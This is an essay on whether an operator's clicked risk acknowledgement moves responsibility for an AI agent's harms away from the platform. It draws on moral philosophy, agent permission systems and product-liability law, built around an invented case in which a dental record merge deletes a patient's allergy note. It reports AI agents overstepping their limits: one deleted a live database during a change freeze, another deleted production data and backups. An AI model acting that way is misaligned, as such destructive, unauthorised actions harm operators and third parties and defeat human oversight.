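# Does Explaining a Risk to a Non-Expert Operator Transfer Responsibility?

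## What operators are asked to accept, and what "responsibility" can mean

A risk acknowledgement is a statement, now usually a click, by which a person confirms knowing that something may go wrong. Companies that supply AI systems ask for one when a customer signs up or turns on a powerful feature, or just before the system does something drastic. Many of the people who click have no technical training, yet they run AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can operate other software. These agents can delete files, send messages and change records. People disagree about whether a click shows that the person understood anything, and about what, if anything, it shifts from the company to the person.

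In an invented case, the manager of a small dental practice notices that many patients appear twice in the practice's records and asks an AI agent to merge the duplicates. The agent requests write access to the live database. A screen explains that the merge could destroy records, and the manager clicks "I understand and accept the risk". The agent then overwrites four hundred records that nobody had backed up. Some weeks later, a dentist at the practice gives a patient a drug the patient is allergic to, because the only note of the allergy was in one of the overwritten records.

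The manager is the operator, the person who instructs and supervises the AI system. (Some AI companies instead use "operator" for a business that builds on their model.) The platform is the company that supplied the agent to the manager and designed its screens and limits, whether or not it trained the underlying model. The patient is a third party, someone the system can harm who neither runs it nor saw any warning. The dentist fits none of these labels neatly, because the dentist also saw no warning but relied on the record and might have caught the error by asking the patient one question.

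Most of the story has real counterparts. In Open Dental, a dental records program, staff choose which of two accounts to keep, and the program shows both sets of details if the names or birth dates differ. The merge is permanent. Most data carries over, but an urgent medical note survives only if it was in the account staff chose to keep, according to Open Dental's *Merge Patients*. An allergy typed only into the other account's note would be missing from the surviving chart, though the old account stays in an archive. An agent that writes straight to the database could bypass both the comparison screen and the archive. MedicalDirector's *Merging Patient Records*, the equivalent page for a medical practice program, includes an instruction to back up the data first.

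Agents have also done this kind of damage to people who know databases far better than a dental manager does. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any change, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives. In April 2026 another agent deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups in nine seconds, as Alger (2026) reported in *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent*. Because PocketOS runs a rental management service, the loss also affected its customers, who had not been supervising any agent.

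### Four senses of responsibility

The manager in the invented case accepted "the risk", but some operators are asked to accept more than that. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode that switches off nearly all of its permission checks. A person starting this mode for the first time is asked in a dialog to "accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks", in the words of Anthropic's documentation. Responsibility for an action can mean several things, and a person might accept one without the others.

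The usual way of separating these senses goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list to AI systems and gives conditions for each of four senses: causing the harm (causal responsibility), deserving blame for it (moral responsibility), owing compensation for it (legal-liability responsibility), and having the duty to prevent it (role responsibility). Hart also listed capacity, the powers of understanding, reasoning and self-control that a person needs in order to answer for anything. Porter and colleagues assume that capacity is present. The dental manager has it too, but lacks expertise.

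The broadest sense of responsibility is causal. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. Many things can pass this test at once, and they don't have to be ranked by importance. The manager's click passes, since the agent would have had no access without it. So do the platform's decision to let an agent write to a live database, the absence of a backup, and the dentist's reliance on the chart. The agent's overwriting passes too, but Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system cannot be legally or morally responsible, so an inquiry into blame or payment cannot stop there. The manager's click does not stop any of the others from being causes.

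On Porter and colleagues' account, it is fair to ask a person for their reasons if they were a cause of the result, could in practice have done otherwise, and were in a position to foresee it. To deserve resentment or punishment, they must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people expect of one another. The manager's click on a warning screen bears mainly on foresight. Without the screen, "nobody told me records could disappear" would be a decent excuse, and the click weakens it. But the manager may have foreseen only an afternoon of retyping addresses. Foreseeing that lost records could lead to a patient's allergic reaction requires knowing both how the dentist uses the chart and how agents go wrong when they merge records. The manager knows only the first, and the platform knows the second but may not know the first. A one-way screen combines this knowledge only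 if its author had the dentist's chart in mind.

Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation. In common-law countries, such as England and the United States, its main basis is negligence. Porter and colleagues list the elements of negligence: the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, breached it, and by the breach caused a harm that falls within the scope of that duty. Liability can also arise from a contract, but with narrow exceptions the parties to a contract owe its duties only to each other. The patient has no contract with the platform and did not click to accept anything, so the patient's claim does not rest on whatever the manager's click settled between manager and platform. Courts can divide the compensation among several defendants. A person can also be liable without being to blame. An employer usually has to pay for the wrongs that employees commit at work,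 so the owner of the dental practice might owe the patient money even if they were on holiday all month.

The duty to prevent harm applies before any harm occurs, while liability arises only afterwards. If the patient had mentioned the allergy in the chair and gone home well, nobody would owe that patient anything, but the missing backup would have been the same lapse. Porter and colleagues propose criteria for assigning such a duty sensibly. Whoever assigns it should state it clearly, and it should suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not clash with their other duties. Porter and colleagues mention drivers of automated cars, who must accept, when they switch to self-driving mode, that they will take over immediately when required, though they often have too little time to do so. The dental manager would be in a similar position if the click meant "keeping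 the records safe is now your job". The manager would then have to know how to copy a live database, or be able to spot one bad merge among four hundred. The platform could have made the copy automatically before the first write.

When people confuse the four senses of responsibility, the blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest to the accident. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Porter and colleagues discuss the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. They write that the safety driver had been negligent but was also the only one held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures.

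### Warnings, dialogs, prompts, contracts and consent

In everyday speech, most of what platforms show operators would be called "warnings", but these differ in what the operator does in response and how much that response covers.

An explanatory warning describes a danger and may explain how to avoid it. The reader does not have to respond to it or even read it. MedicalDirector's note is a useful example because it pairs the danger (the merge is permanent) with a precaution (back up first).

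An acknowledgement dialog shows a warning and stops the operator from continuing until they press a button, so the platform has a record that somebody pressed it. The dialog the dental manager saw combines two claims. "I understand" describes the manager's state of mind, and could be false even if the manager meant it sincerely. "Accept the risk" sounds more like a promise, though it is unclear to whom and what it covers. One acceptance can also apply to later sessions. If a person accepts the Claude Code dialog described above, Anthropic's program saves the answer and skips the question in later sessions.

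With a permission prompt, the agent asks to take one particular action, and a refusal stops that action. An example would be "Merge these two accounts for Maria Lopez, born on different dates?" The dental manager never saw such a prompt. A single click allowed every later write to the database, so the manager had no occasion to look at any of the four hundred merges before it happened.

Clickwrap is a contract that a person accepts by clicking a button or ticking a box, usually without opening the text. It deals with rights and money and need not mention any specific danger. Some services don't require a click, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) bind anyone who accesses the service. They make users responsible for all actions the system takes on their behalf and, as far as the law allows, limit what Anthropic can owe a user to $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is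 greater. They also contain an indemnity, a promise by users to cover the company's losses from claims connected with their use of the service. If the dental platform had similar terms and a court upheld them, the manager might have to reimburse the platform for a patient's successful claim against it.

Terms like these are common. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the consumer terms of six AI services (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT) as of November 2025. All six made users solely responsible for keeping inputs and outputs within the provider's rules, and liable for both, particularly when third parties complain. None offered guidance on how to control the outputs. Pandit and colleagues object that outputs depend on the model and hidden instructions as well as the user's input, so users have no means of meeting this responsibility.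 This is the same complaint as the one about the self-driving car.

Informed consent is a concept from medicine and research ethics. A person gives it if they have learned the relevant facts, understand them and are free to refuse. A dialog or a conversation may help them meet these conditions, but seeing a dialog is not enough. The dental manager was free to refuse the merge, though that meant keeping the duplicates, and knew one relevant fact, that the merge could destroy records. The manager may not have known that there was no backup. The patient did not consent in any sense.

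### How current agents ask

Agent permission systems have changed quickly and differ from product to product. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that the agents tended towards two extremes, either repeatedly stopping to ask the user or having a second AI model review actions, with the user able to see and control little of what it decides. They also reviewed 21 proposals, mostly from research papers, for letting users set an agent's permissions. None combined low user effort, formally grounded rules and predictable enforcement.

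Claude Code shows both extremes in one product. In Manual mode it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode a second model, called the classifier, checks actions and blocks those it judges dangerous, such as mass deletion in cloud storage or changes to a live production system. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. Auto mode began as an optional research preview and is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. In those sessions, unless the person changes the mode, a model does most of the reviewing that a person used to do.

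Claude Cowork, which needs no command line, is closer to what a dental manager might use than Claude Code, which is for programmers. It offers manual approval, automatic approval with a safety check, or no approvals, and in every mode it asks before permanently deleting a file. That rule might not have helped the practice, because overwriting a database row may not count as deleting a file. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* tells users that they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command", but also that they remain responsible for all the actions Claude takes on their behalf. Both statements can be true only if being "responsible" for an action doesn't require having checked it.

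OpenAI sorts actions by risk, and its *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from "Always ask", through automatic approval of reading or of low-risk actions, to "Allow all actions". Its examples of actions that may need additional review include editing or deleting a record. When ChatGPT does ask, a card shows the app and the proposed action, and the user can decline it, allow it once or, in some cases, allow all such actions from then on.

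Neither extreme would have suited the dental manager. Asking about each merge would have meant four hundred cards, and people often approve such requests without reading them. Automatic review would have meant few cards or none, and a model would have decided whether two similar names belonged to one patient. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a survey by Wang and colleagues of 59 papers and 21 production systems. They argue that agent security is mainly a problem of how agents and people interact, because current mechanisms leave people with either approval fatigue, where they approve by reflex after too many requests, or an agent that nobody controls.

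### The decisions in order

Anyone who gives a non-expert such an agent, or later judges whether a platform did so properly, has several decisions to make, and their order matters because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary. The first is which of the four kinds of responsibility an acknowledged warning can transfer at all, since that limits what any warning screen could achieve. The next decisions are what to hand over and whether to warn about a danger or remove it by design. If the dental platform copies the database before the first write, or lets the agent work only on a copy, most of what its screen had to explain no longer applies.

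For the risks that remain, somebody has to write an explanation that the manager can act on and decide when and how often to show it. The platform then has to check whether the manager understood it. Medical researchers have tested patients' understanding for decades, and their results bear on what a platform could usefully build. The platform also has to decide what records to keep and work out what they would prove. If harm occurs, a court or an insurer then has to divide responsibility among the platform, the practice and anyone else involved, using whatever evidence the earlier decisions left.

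## Which responsibilities an acknowledged warning can move

Clicking to acknowledge a warning does not change what caused a harm. Blame, liability and the duty to prevent harm are easier to move, because people can change what they owe one another by agreeing to things. *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), by the Harvard moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, begins with somebody rushing to finish a project who clicks "Agree" on a software update without reading the terms, and later wonders whether the small print assigned half their income to Bill Gates. Scanlon says the thought is mildly troubling because everyone believes that a click can shift obligations. It is harder to say when a click does so.

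### The argument from consent

The usual argument for transfer rests on the legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, roughly "a willing person suffers no wrong". An adult who knows about a danger, could easily avoid it and goes ahead anyway has no complaint about the result. Scanlon describes a will-based view that would explain this. It holds that every person has a basic moral power to give up a right, and that a choice exercises this power if it really expresses the person's will. Choices made in ignorance or under coercion don't, because nobody wills what they don't know about or what someone else has forced on them. A climber who reads a gym's waiver, understands that people fall off the wall and signs it seems to fit this view well.

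For a warning to move responsibility from a platform to an operator in this way, five conditions have to hold:

1. Disclosure: somebody told the operator what could go wrong.
2. Understanding: the operator grasped it well enough to weigh it.
3. A real option to refuse: the operator could say no at a bearable cost.
4. Power to prevent the harm: the operator could notice trouble in time and stop it.
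5. A risk of one's own: the harm, if it came, would fall on the person who accepted it.

Disclosure, understanding and refusal follow directly from the will-based view. The last condition follows from the maxim, which covers only the complaints of the person who was willing. Power to prevent the harm is a separate condition because being able to refuse is not always enough. A climber can prevent the harm by staying on the ground, but someone supervising a machine must also be able to prevent harm once it is running. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts, lists what a supervisor needs: the causal power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating a problem. AI agents make all of these harder to provide. The supervisor may see only the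 final output when the damage happened earlier, in a subtask that the agent delegated, and an agent may act faster than a person can review.

The dental manager meets only some of the conditions. Disclosure and understanding were partial, since the manager knew that records could be lost but perhaps not that nobody had a copy. The manager was free to refuse, but would have been less free if the practice's owner had ordered the merge done by Friday. After clicking to approve, the manager could no longer prevent the harm, because one approval covered four hundred changes. The manager was also not the one at risk of an allergic reaction.

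On this argument, the click can move at most the manager's own complaint about having to retype records, plus the practice's complaint if the manager had the authority to speak for it. Scanlon's work gives a reason to doubt that it moves even that.

### Scanlon's hazardous waste

Scanlon tests the argument with an example he first gave in a lecture, *The Significance of Choice* (1988), and returned to in his book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

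The officials of a town have to move hazardous waste that has lain for years in an illegal dump near people's homes. If they leave it there, it will eventually seep into the water supply, but digging it up will release dangerous chemicals into the air. The officials choose a remote new site, put high fences and large warning signs around both places, wet the waste down, carry it in covered trucks and do the work when few people are about. Even so, enough will escape to damage the lungs of people who are directly exposed and unusually sensitive. Anyone who stays indoors and away from the site will be safe, so the officials use newspapers, mailings, radio, television and loudspeaker trucks to tell everyone to do that.

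Some people come to harm anyway. One man never hears about the danger and goes for his usual walk. A woman hears the warnings but doesn't take them seriously, sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence to see how the work is going. Scanlon stipulates that the officials did everything anyone could reasonably expect, so neither has a claim, but the reasons seem to differ. The walker has no claim because there is a limit to the trouble others must take to protect him, while the climber seems to have none because of what she did.

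Scanlon calls this second thought the Forfeiture View. It holds that the climber gave up her right to complain by choosing to go in. Scanlon imagines another woman who knows the danger, considers her age and health, and decides that a perfect day for an outdoor project she cares about is worth the risk. Her decision may be quite sensible, but on the Forfeiture View she has given up her right to complain just as the climber has.

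Scanlon thinks people should resist this view despite its strong appeal. He proposes instead that what matters is how good a position the person was in to choose. A warning is valuable because people want some control over whether a danger reaches them, and the officials owe it for the same reason they owe fences and covered trucks. Someone who has had enough of these protections can't complain of the result, even if they never decided to take a risk. He supports this with the example of a man who hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. Although this man never chose to take the risk, Scanlon judges him as responsible for his injury as the climber is for hers, because he too had the chance to avoid it under good conditions.

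Scanlon argues that a harm can count against the officials even if the person could have avoided it without giving anything up. His reason is that people know they sometimes choose badly, even when they can see they are doing so, and it is reasonable to want some protection from one's own mistakes.

The two views differ over the dental manager. On the Forfeiture View, what matters is whether the manager knowingly clicked. On Scanlon's, the click is one consideration among several, and the platform also has to show what it did besides warning the manager. A copy of the database made before the first change would have been the equivalent of the covered truck, but the platform did not make one. Scanlon also explains why the click looks so decisive afterwards. Choices stand out, he writes, "because they are the last justifying elements to enter the picture", while the background that gives them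 their force is easy to overlook. Here, everyone can point to the click after the merge, but nobody had checked whether a backup existed.

In the 2013 paper, Scanlon returns to the gym waiver and supposes that the climber signed it without reading it because he was trying to impress a woman. The waiver can still bind him if he should reasonably have understood what he was signing. Whether it does depends on how much he stands to lose and on the burden on others if such waivers never counted. An operator therefore does not automatically avoid responsibility by not having read a warning. For very high stakes, such as marriage or signing away large amounts of property, Scanlon accepts that anything less than explicit and conscious agreement may not protect people enough. If permanent changes to medical records belong in that group, as seems plausible, a button that people press by habit would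 not be enough.

### Voorhoeve's reply

Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks neither view is right. In *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* (2007), he turns the example into a choice between two policies. Under the first, the officials send everyone a standard warning, and they can predict that one person, Curious, will go to look and develop incurable emphysema. Under the second, they pay for more vivid warnings that would keep even Curious at home, but they cannot afford to warn everyone, and a man called Walker, who never hears of the danger, suffers equally severe damage. A common response is to prefer the standard warning, because Curious could have avoided the harm and Walker could not.

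Voorhoeve argues that Scanlon cannot explain this preference. If a warning is valuable because it makes injury less likely, then it had no value for Curious, whose curiosity it aroused. Scanlon answers that people in general have reason to value warnings, and that nobody can be expected to work out what each individual needs. Voorhoeve replies that the officials only need to know how a population reacts to different warnings, which governments routinely collect information about, and not who Curious is. He also thinks that the man who forgot is no counterexample to the Forfeiture View, since carelessness may be one of several ways to lose a complaint.

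Voorhoeve objects to forfeiture by imagining one more policy, in which the officials dig under a cover, so that exposure causes nothing worse than a week of coughing. Curious then stays at home because there is nothing to see, but the cover uses up the money for a warning, so Walker is not warned and gets the cough. A believer in forfeiture has to reject the cover, because Walker could complain of his cough but Curious could not complain of the emphysema she would otherwise get. Voorhoeve finds rejecting it plainly wrong. He proposes judging an informed person's situation by both what she could achieve and how strongly the circumstances tempt her to choose badly, and an uninformed person's situation only by how it turns out.

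This seems to describe a software company better than Scanlon's original story does. A platform with many thousands of customers can't tell which of them will click through a merge warning without thinking, but it can be sure that some will, and it could count them. On Voorhoeve's account, because each of them could have stopped, the platform has a reason to put other people's unavoidable harms first. But a large, predictable loss among people who click carelessly can outweigh a small unavoidable one.

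### The case for letting people take risks

All this protection can also demean the people it protects. One reason Scanlon gives for valuing choice is symbolic: where society expects people to decide something for themselves, taking the decision away marks them as less than competent. He mentions teenagers who feel humiliated when their mothers insist on choosing their clothes. An adult who wants to use a powerful tool and is told that it is too dangerous for people like them has a similar but stronger grievance.

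Scanlon takes resentment of paternalism seriously in his lecture. Most people, he notes, don't want others to supervise their choices and don't want to supervise anyone else's. So giving a person a fair opportunity to avoid a danger is often enough, and the rest is up to them. Resentment of paternalism is most justified where people disagree about whether the choice is a mistake. It is least justified where the choice expresses little about anybody and nearly everyone is prone to the same error, so that a restriction does not single out a group as inferior. Even then, some people regard a fine for not wearing a seat belt, or just a brief buzzer, as a significant loss of freedom, though Scanlon calls the loss trivial.

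The philosopher Schlossberger draws a related distinction between choices by which people declare something about themselves and what he calls mere choice. His example is the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car with a vulnerable fuel tank that a safety shield could have protected. Fitting the shield to every car would have taken away the buyer's option to decline it, but that is a mere choice, and losing it reduces autonomy only slightly.

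The distinction also helps with AI agents. A photographer who lets an agent weed out old holiday pictures, knows that it may delete a few good ones and prefers a free evening to a perfect archive can meet every condition on the list. It would be insulting to refuse that person or to require a course on data recovery first. The dental manager's choice of whether to use an agent for record-keeping at all also deserves respect, but it is hard to see what the manager would lose if the platform always made a copy first. Offering the agent only to trained database administrators would be much harder to defend than automatic copying, since it would exclude people like the manager for a weakness that a better default could cover.

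### Why the manager cannot accept the patient's risk

The autonomy argument concerns people's authority over their own lives, so it gives the manager no authority over the patient's life. When people consent to a risk, they release someone else from a duty owed to them. The platform and the practice also have duties to the patient, and only the patient can release them from those duties.

This limit is easy to miss if the aim is to minimise the combined costs of accidents and precautions, because everyone's gains and losses then go into a single total and who agreed to what matters little. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, contrasts this with the deontological view, on which morality is about how people should relate to one another and the separateness of persons is fundamental. On that view, questions about risk are about what particular people owe each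 other. Scanlon's test similarly requires a policy to be justifiable to each person it affects, on grounds that this person could not reasonably reject. The manager's acceptance of the risk might justify the policy to the manager, but the patient can reasonably reject that justification.

The patient is like the man who went for his usual walk, except that nobody tried to warn the patient. The officials could answer the walker only by pointing to their other precautions: the fences, the wetting down and the remote site. To answer the patient, a platform must likewise point to measures that protect people who never see its screens.

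Health workers accept risks on behalf of patients every day. Any record system can fail, including paper, and no dentist asks each patient to approve the filing. This is acceptable because the risk is reasonable given what patients gain from the system and the precautions in place. A manager's agreement does not make an unreasonable risk acceptable.

The manager can still help protect the patient by taking on a duty, such as promising to check every merged chart before the next appointment. If the manager has the time and skill to keep that promise, it adds to the patient's protection without reducing the platform's own duty.

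### Blame without control

People often blame an operator without checking any of the conditions. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) contrasts a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, with a moral crumple zone, which protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human. Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, though she expects those perceptions to influence liability.

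Her oldest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally choked off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and the cooling water drained away. Backup pipes were useless because somebody had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed its position. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that the system had too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

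The operators did make the accident worse. They had the power to act but not the information to act well, and the people who designed the control room and put off the repairs had more influence over that information than the operators did. Elish does not think operators are blamed for every accident with a complex machine. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The overdoses had come to light slowly, and by the time the public heard of them, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

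The Uber crash in Arizona is a harder case, because the safety driver could have prevented it by watching the road. *Uber self-driving car test driver pleads guilty to endangerment* (Riess and Sottile) reports that, according to a federal investigation, she was watching television on her phone. Elish writes that the car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Uber's self-driving mode disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud and Snow, 2023). She deserved some blame, but Uber had given her the task of watching a machine that rarely required her to intervene, which people are known to do badly.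 Her acceptance of the job did not justify the company's decision to disable the Volvo's safety features.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many current approaches to AI safety also push the job of noticing and controlling risk onto operators and users. They describe the result as "laundering responsibility for safety".

Operators' own sense of responsibility can also be a poor guide. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. In each one, participants saw six actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. It never greyed out a correct action. The last emergency had no correct action, so that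 everyone would experience at least one crash.

Participants with only one possible action felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six, and they felt they had caused less and known less. The differences among the other three groups were not significant. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were about the same in every group, so the developer was not held more responsible even when operators felt less responsible. This was a simulation without real consequences, and participants with one possible action also made better decisions, so they had fewer crashes to feel responsible for.

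Participants could always reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues suspect that this was a pseudo-choice, because doing nothing could not save the drone. Choosing between "Accept the risk" and "Cancel" may also be a pseudo-choice for an operator who needs the job done. Participants with several options may instead have felt more responsible than they were, since at least one of the crashes they felt responsible for was unavoidable. An operator who sincerely takes all the blame after an accident may therefore be wrong.

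### What disclosing does to the discloser

A warning affects the person who receives it, but it may also change how the person who gives it behaves. The best evidence comes from experiments on conflicts of interest, where an adviser gains if the client makes a particular choice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), disclosing the conflict made the advice more biased.

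*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes a study in which some participants estimated the value of a jar of coins, earning more for accuracy, with advice from others who had better information. In two of the groups, the advisers earned money only if the estimate was too high, and in one of these groups the estimators were told this. Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. As a result, disclosure increased the advisers' earnings and reduced the estimators'.

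One proposed explanation is that advisers exaggerate because they expect clients to discount the advice. Another is that advisers feel licensed to be less scrupulous once the client has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found the same pattern with estimates of house prices in Pittsburgh. In a further study, people judged misleading a client less unethical if disclosure had come first, which supports the licensing explanation.

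Later results are mixed. In 2019 Sunita Sah repeated the house-price study and again found more biased advice after disclosure. She found little or no support for separate effects on the clients' judgement, though when she combined the two studies the clients were financially worse off. At least one other experiment found no licensing, exaggeration or harm to clients. Outside this field, *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* describes three failures to reproduce an earlier finding that people who write about their own good traits then behave less generously. The largest attempt had 940 participants.

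Other researchers found that disclosure reduces bias when clients get feedback on the advice or can punish advisers, or when professional norms put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that the advisers in these experiments were often telling detectable lies. In one experiment, the system automatically penalised bad advisers at a client's request. Real advisers can usually believe, or at least claim, that their advice was honest. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the point is fair, and it suggests that disclosure works better where somebody can check afterwards what the discloser did.

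None of these experiments involved a company warning customers about a dangerous product, so applying them to AI platforms is an inference. Still, a product team debating whether to build an automatic backup may find it easier to postpone the work once the product displays a warning that records may be lost, even if nobody on the team is cynical.

A more hopeful result comes from Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare*, in which advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Without disclosure, 63 per cent took the payments that created one, but only 33 per cent did so when they would have to disclose it, and their advice was less biased (Medical Xpress, 2014). A duty to disclose can therefore help when the discloser is able to remove what would be embarrassing to admit. For example, a platform that had to tell every customer that its agent would edit their only copy might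 well decide to make a second copy. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, argues on similar grounds that policy should shift from revealing conflicts to resolving them.

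## Deciding whether to warn or to remove the risk

A platform that finds a danger in its product can change the product or warn people. Warning them is usually quicker and cheaper, but safety engineers' rule is to design the hazard out where possible, guard against what is left, and warn only about whatever remains. Product liability lawyers use the same rule and call it the safety hierarchy.

The *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), ranks five ways to control a workplace hazard. An employer should first try to eliminate the hazard, for instance by changing a process so that nobody needs a toxic chemical. Next comes substituting something safer, such as plant-based ink for solvent-based ink, and then engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation. Administrative controls like training and job rotation rank fourth, and protective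 equipment ranks last. A warning, like training, works by changing what people do, so it belongs near the bottom.

The order depends on how much effort each step requires from people. A guard on a machine still works when the worker is tired, while training and gloves depend on constant effort from workers and supervisors. According to the CDC, the best guards also resist tampering and don't make the job harder. Engineering controls can cost more at first but tend to cost less to run, and eliminating a hazard may be cheapest while a product is still being designed.

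### What each option would cost the dental practice

The strictest protection for the dental practice would be to give the agent read-only access, so that it could not destroy anything. It would search the records and list pairs of accounts that seem to belong to the same patient, and staff would merge them in the practice's ordinary program. But at two minutes a pair, four hundred merges would take more than thirteen hours, which is much of the work the manager wanted to avoid. Staff could also lose the allergy note themselves by keeping the wrong account.

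If the agent merges the records in a copy, someone at the practice still has to inspect the result before it goes live. The practice keeps treating patients in the meantime, so by evening the live records contain notes that the copy lacks. Either the practice stops making entries while the agent works, perhaps over a weekend, or the platform has to build a way to combine the two versions. The copy also holds everyone's medical details and needs the same protection as the original.

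An automatic backup costs little more than storage, but it has to be kept where the agent can't reach it, because the agent that wiped PocketOS's database deleted the backups too. A backup would have saved the practice's data but might not have protected the patient, because the dentist could have relied on the chart before anyone noticed the loss. By the time someone did, restoring the whole database would erase several weeks of newer entries, so the platform also needs a way to restore single charts.

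Hiding the discarded account before deleting it gives people time to notice a mistaken merge. It would be better to keep the account until a dentist has seen the patient and confirmed the merged chart than to delete it after thirty days. Many people see a dentist only every six months or so, and thirty days would run out before most of the four hundred patients came back. Waiting for the dentist's confirmation means storing some duplicates for a year or more and asking the dentist for an extra minute at the next visit.

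The platform could also require an expert's sign-off. A small practice has no database administrator, so it would have to pay for one or wait for the platform to supply one. It would also have to choose the right kind of expert, because a database administrator might not see why a line about penicillin matters and a dentist might not think of backups. Either expert could start approving by reflex over the course of four hundred merges.

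The easiest way to protect the patient is probably to change how the program merges accounts. If it always carried allergy notes from both accounts into the surviving chart, this accident would not have happened. Some charts would then contain outdated or contradictory notes, and the dentist would have to ask the patient about them, but a mistaken note about penicillin is much less dangerous than a missing one. The program could also refuse to merge accounts with different birth dates. Neither measure requires the manager to do anything, but the people who run the platform will only think of them if somebody there knows what dentists use charts for.

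### How US law came to prefer design

American law used to protect sellers who gave warnings more than it does now. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which are not binding until a court adopts them. Under section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts (1965), even a careful seller is liable for injuries from a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Comment j, a note to that section, makes a large exception for sellers who gave a warning. They could "reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", and a product that was safe if people followed the warning was not defective.

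Comment j would have helped the dental platform. Its screen warned that the merge could destroy records, and a manager who heeded the warning and cancelled would have lost no records. But the only way to follow such a warning is not to use the feature.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court raised an early objection in *Uloth v. City Tank Corp* (1978), saying that a designer could not escape liability just by warning of a danger if a slight change in design would prevent serious injury. The Third Restatement (1998) contains an illustration based on the case. A worker jumps onto the back step of a moving garbage truck and loses his balance, and the compacting machinery severs his foot. The truck had a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away, but it could not keep him from losing his balance.

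Under comment l to section 2 of the Third Restatement, which replaces the old rule, a warning is not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". A maker that can reasonably adopt a safer design must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place. This is because warnings may not reach users, and users may be inattentive or not motivated enough to comply. If no safer design is reasonable, a good warning is normally enough.

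The same year, the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) applied this approach to a man injured despite a good warning on the product. Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch Goodrich tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel rim. A 16-inch tyre slips over a 16.5-inch rim but can't seat against its edge. If someone keeps pumping in air, the bead (the steel-wired inner edge that grips the rim) breaks explosively. The tyre's label had a picture of an exploding tyre throwing a worker into the air, and warnings never to mount the tyre on a 16.5-inch rim or lean over it while inflating it. Martinez was leaning over it when it exploded, and the wheel struck his head.

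Martinez argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger bead, and did not complain about the label. Goodrich's bead consisted of parallel wires with a splice that was prone to break, while some competitors used a single thicker wire wound by computer. Goodrich's own expert testified that on the wrong rim the spliced bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch, while the single-wire bead would not break below 130. General Tire had used a single-wire bead since 1982 in the same type of tyre as Martinez's. Goodrich adopted one for a related type in 1991, a year after it made the tyre that injured him. A Goodrich engineer agreed in court that design matters more than warnings, because people may not see a warning but always encounter the design.

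The jury attributed the accident entirely to Goodrich and awarded $5.5 million in compensation, plus punitive damages that an appeals court removed. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the finding that the tyre was defective by five votes to four. The label was still a factor for the jury to weigh, along with the alternative design and its costs, but Goodrich lost because it had argued that the label was decisive.

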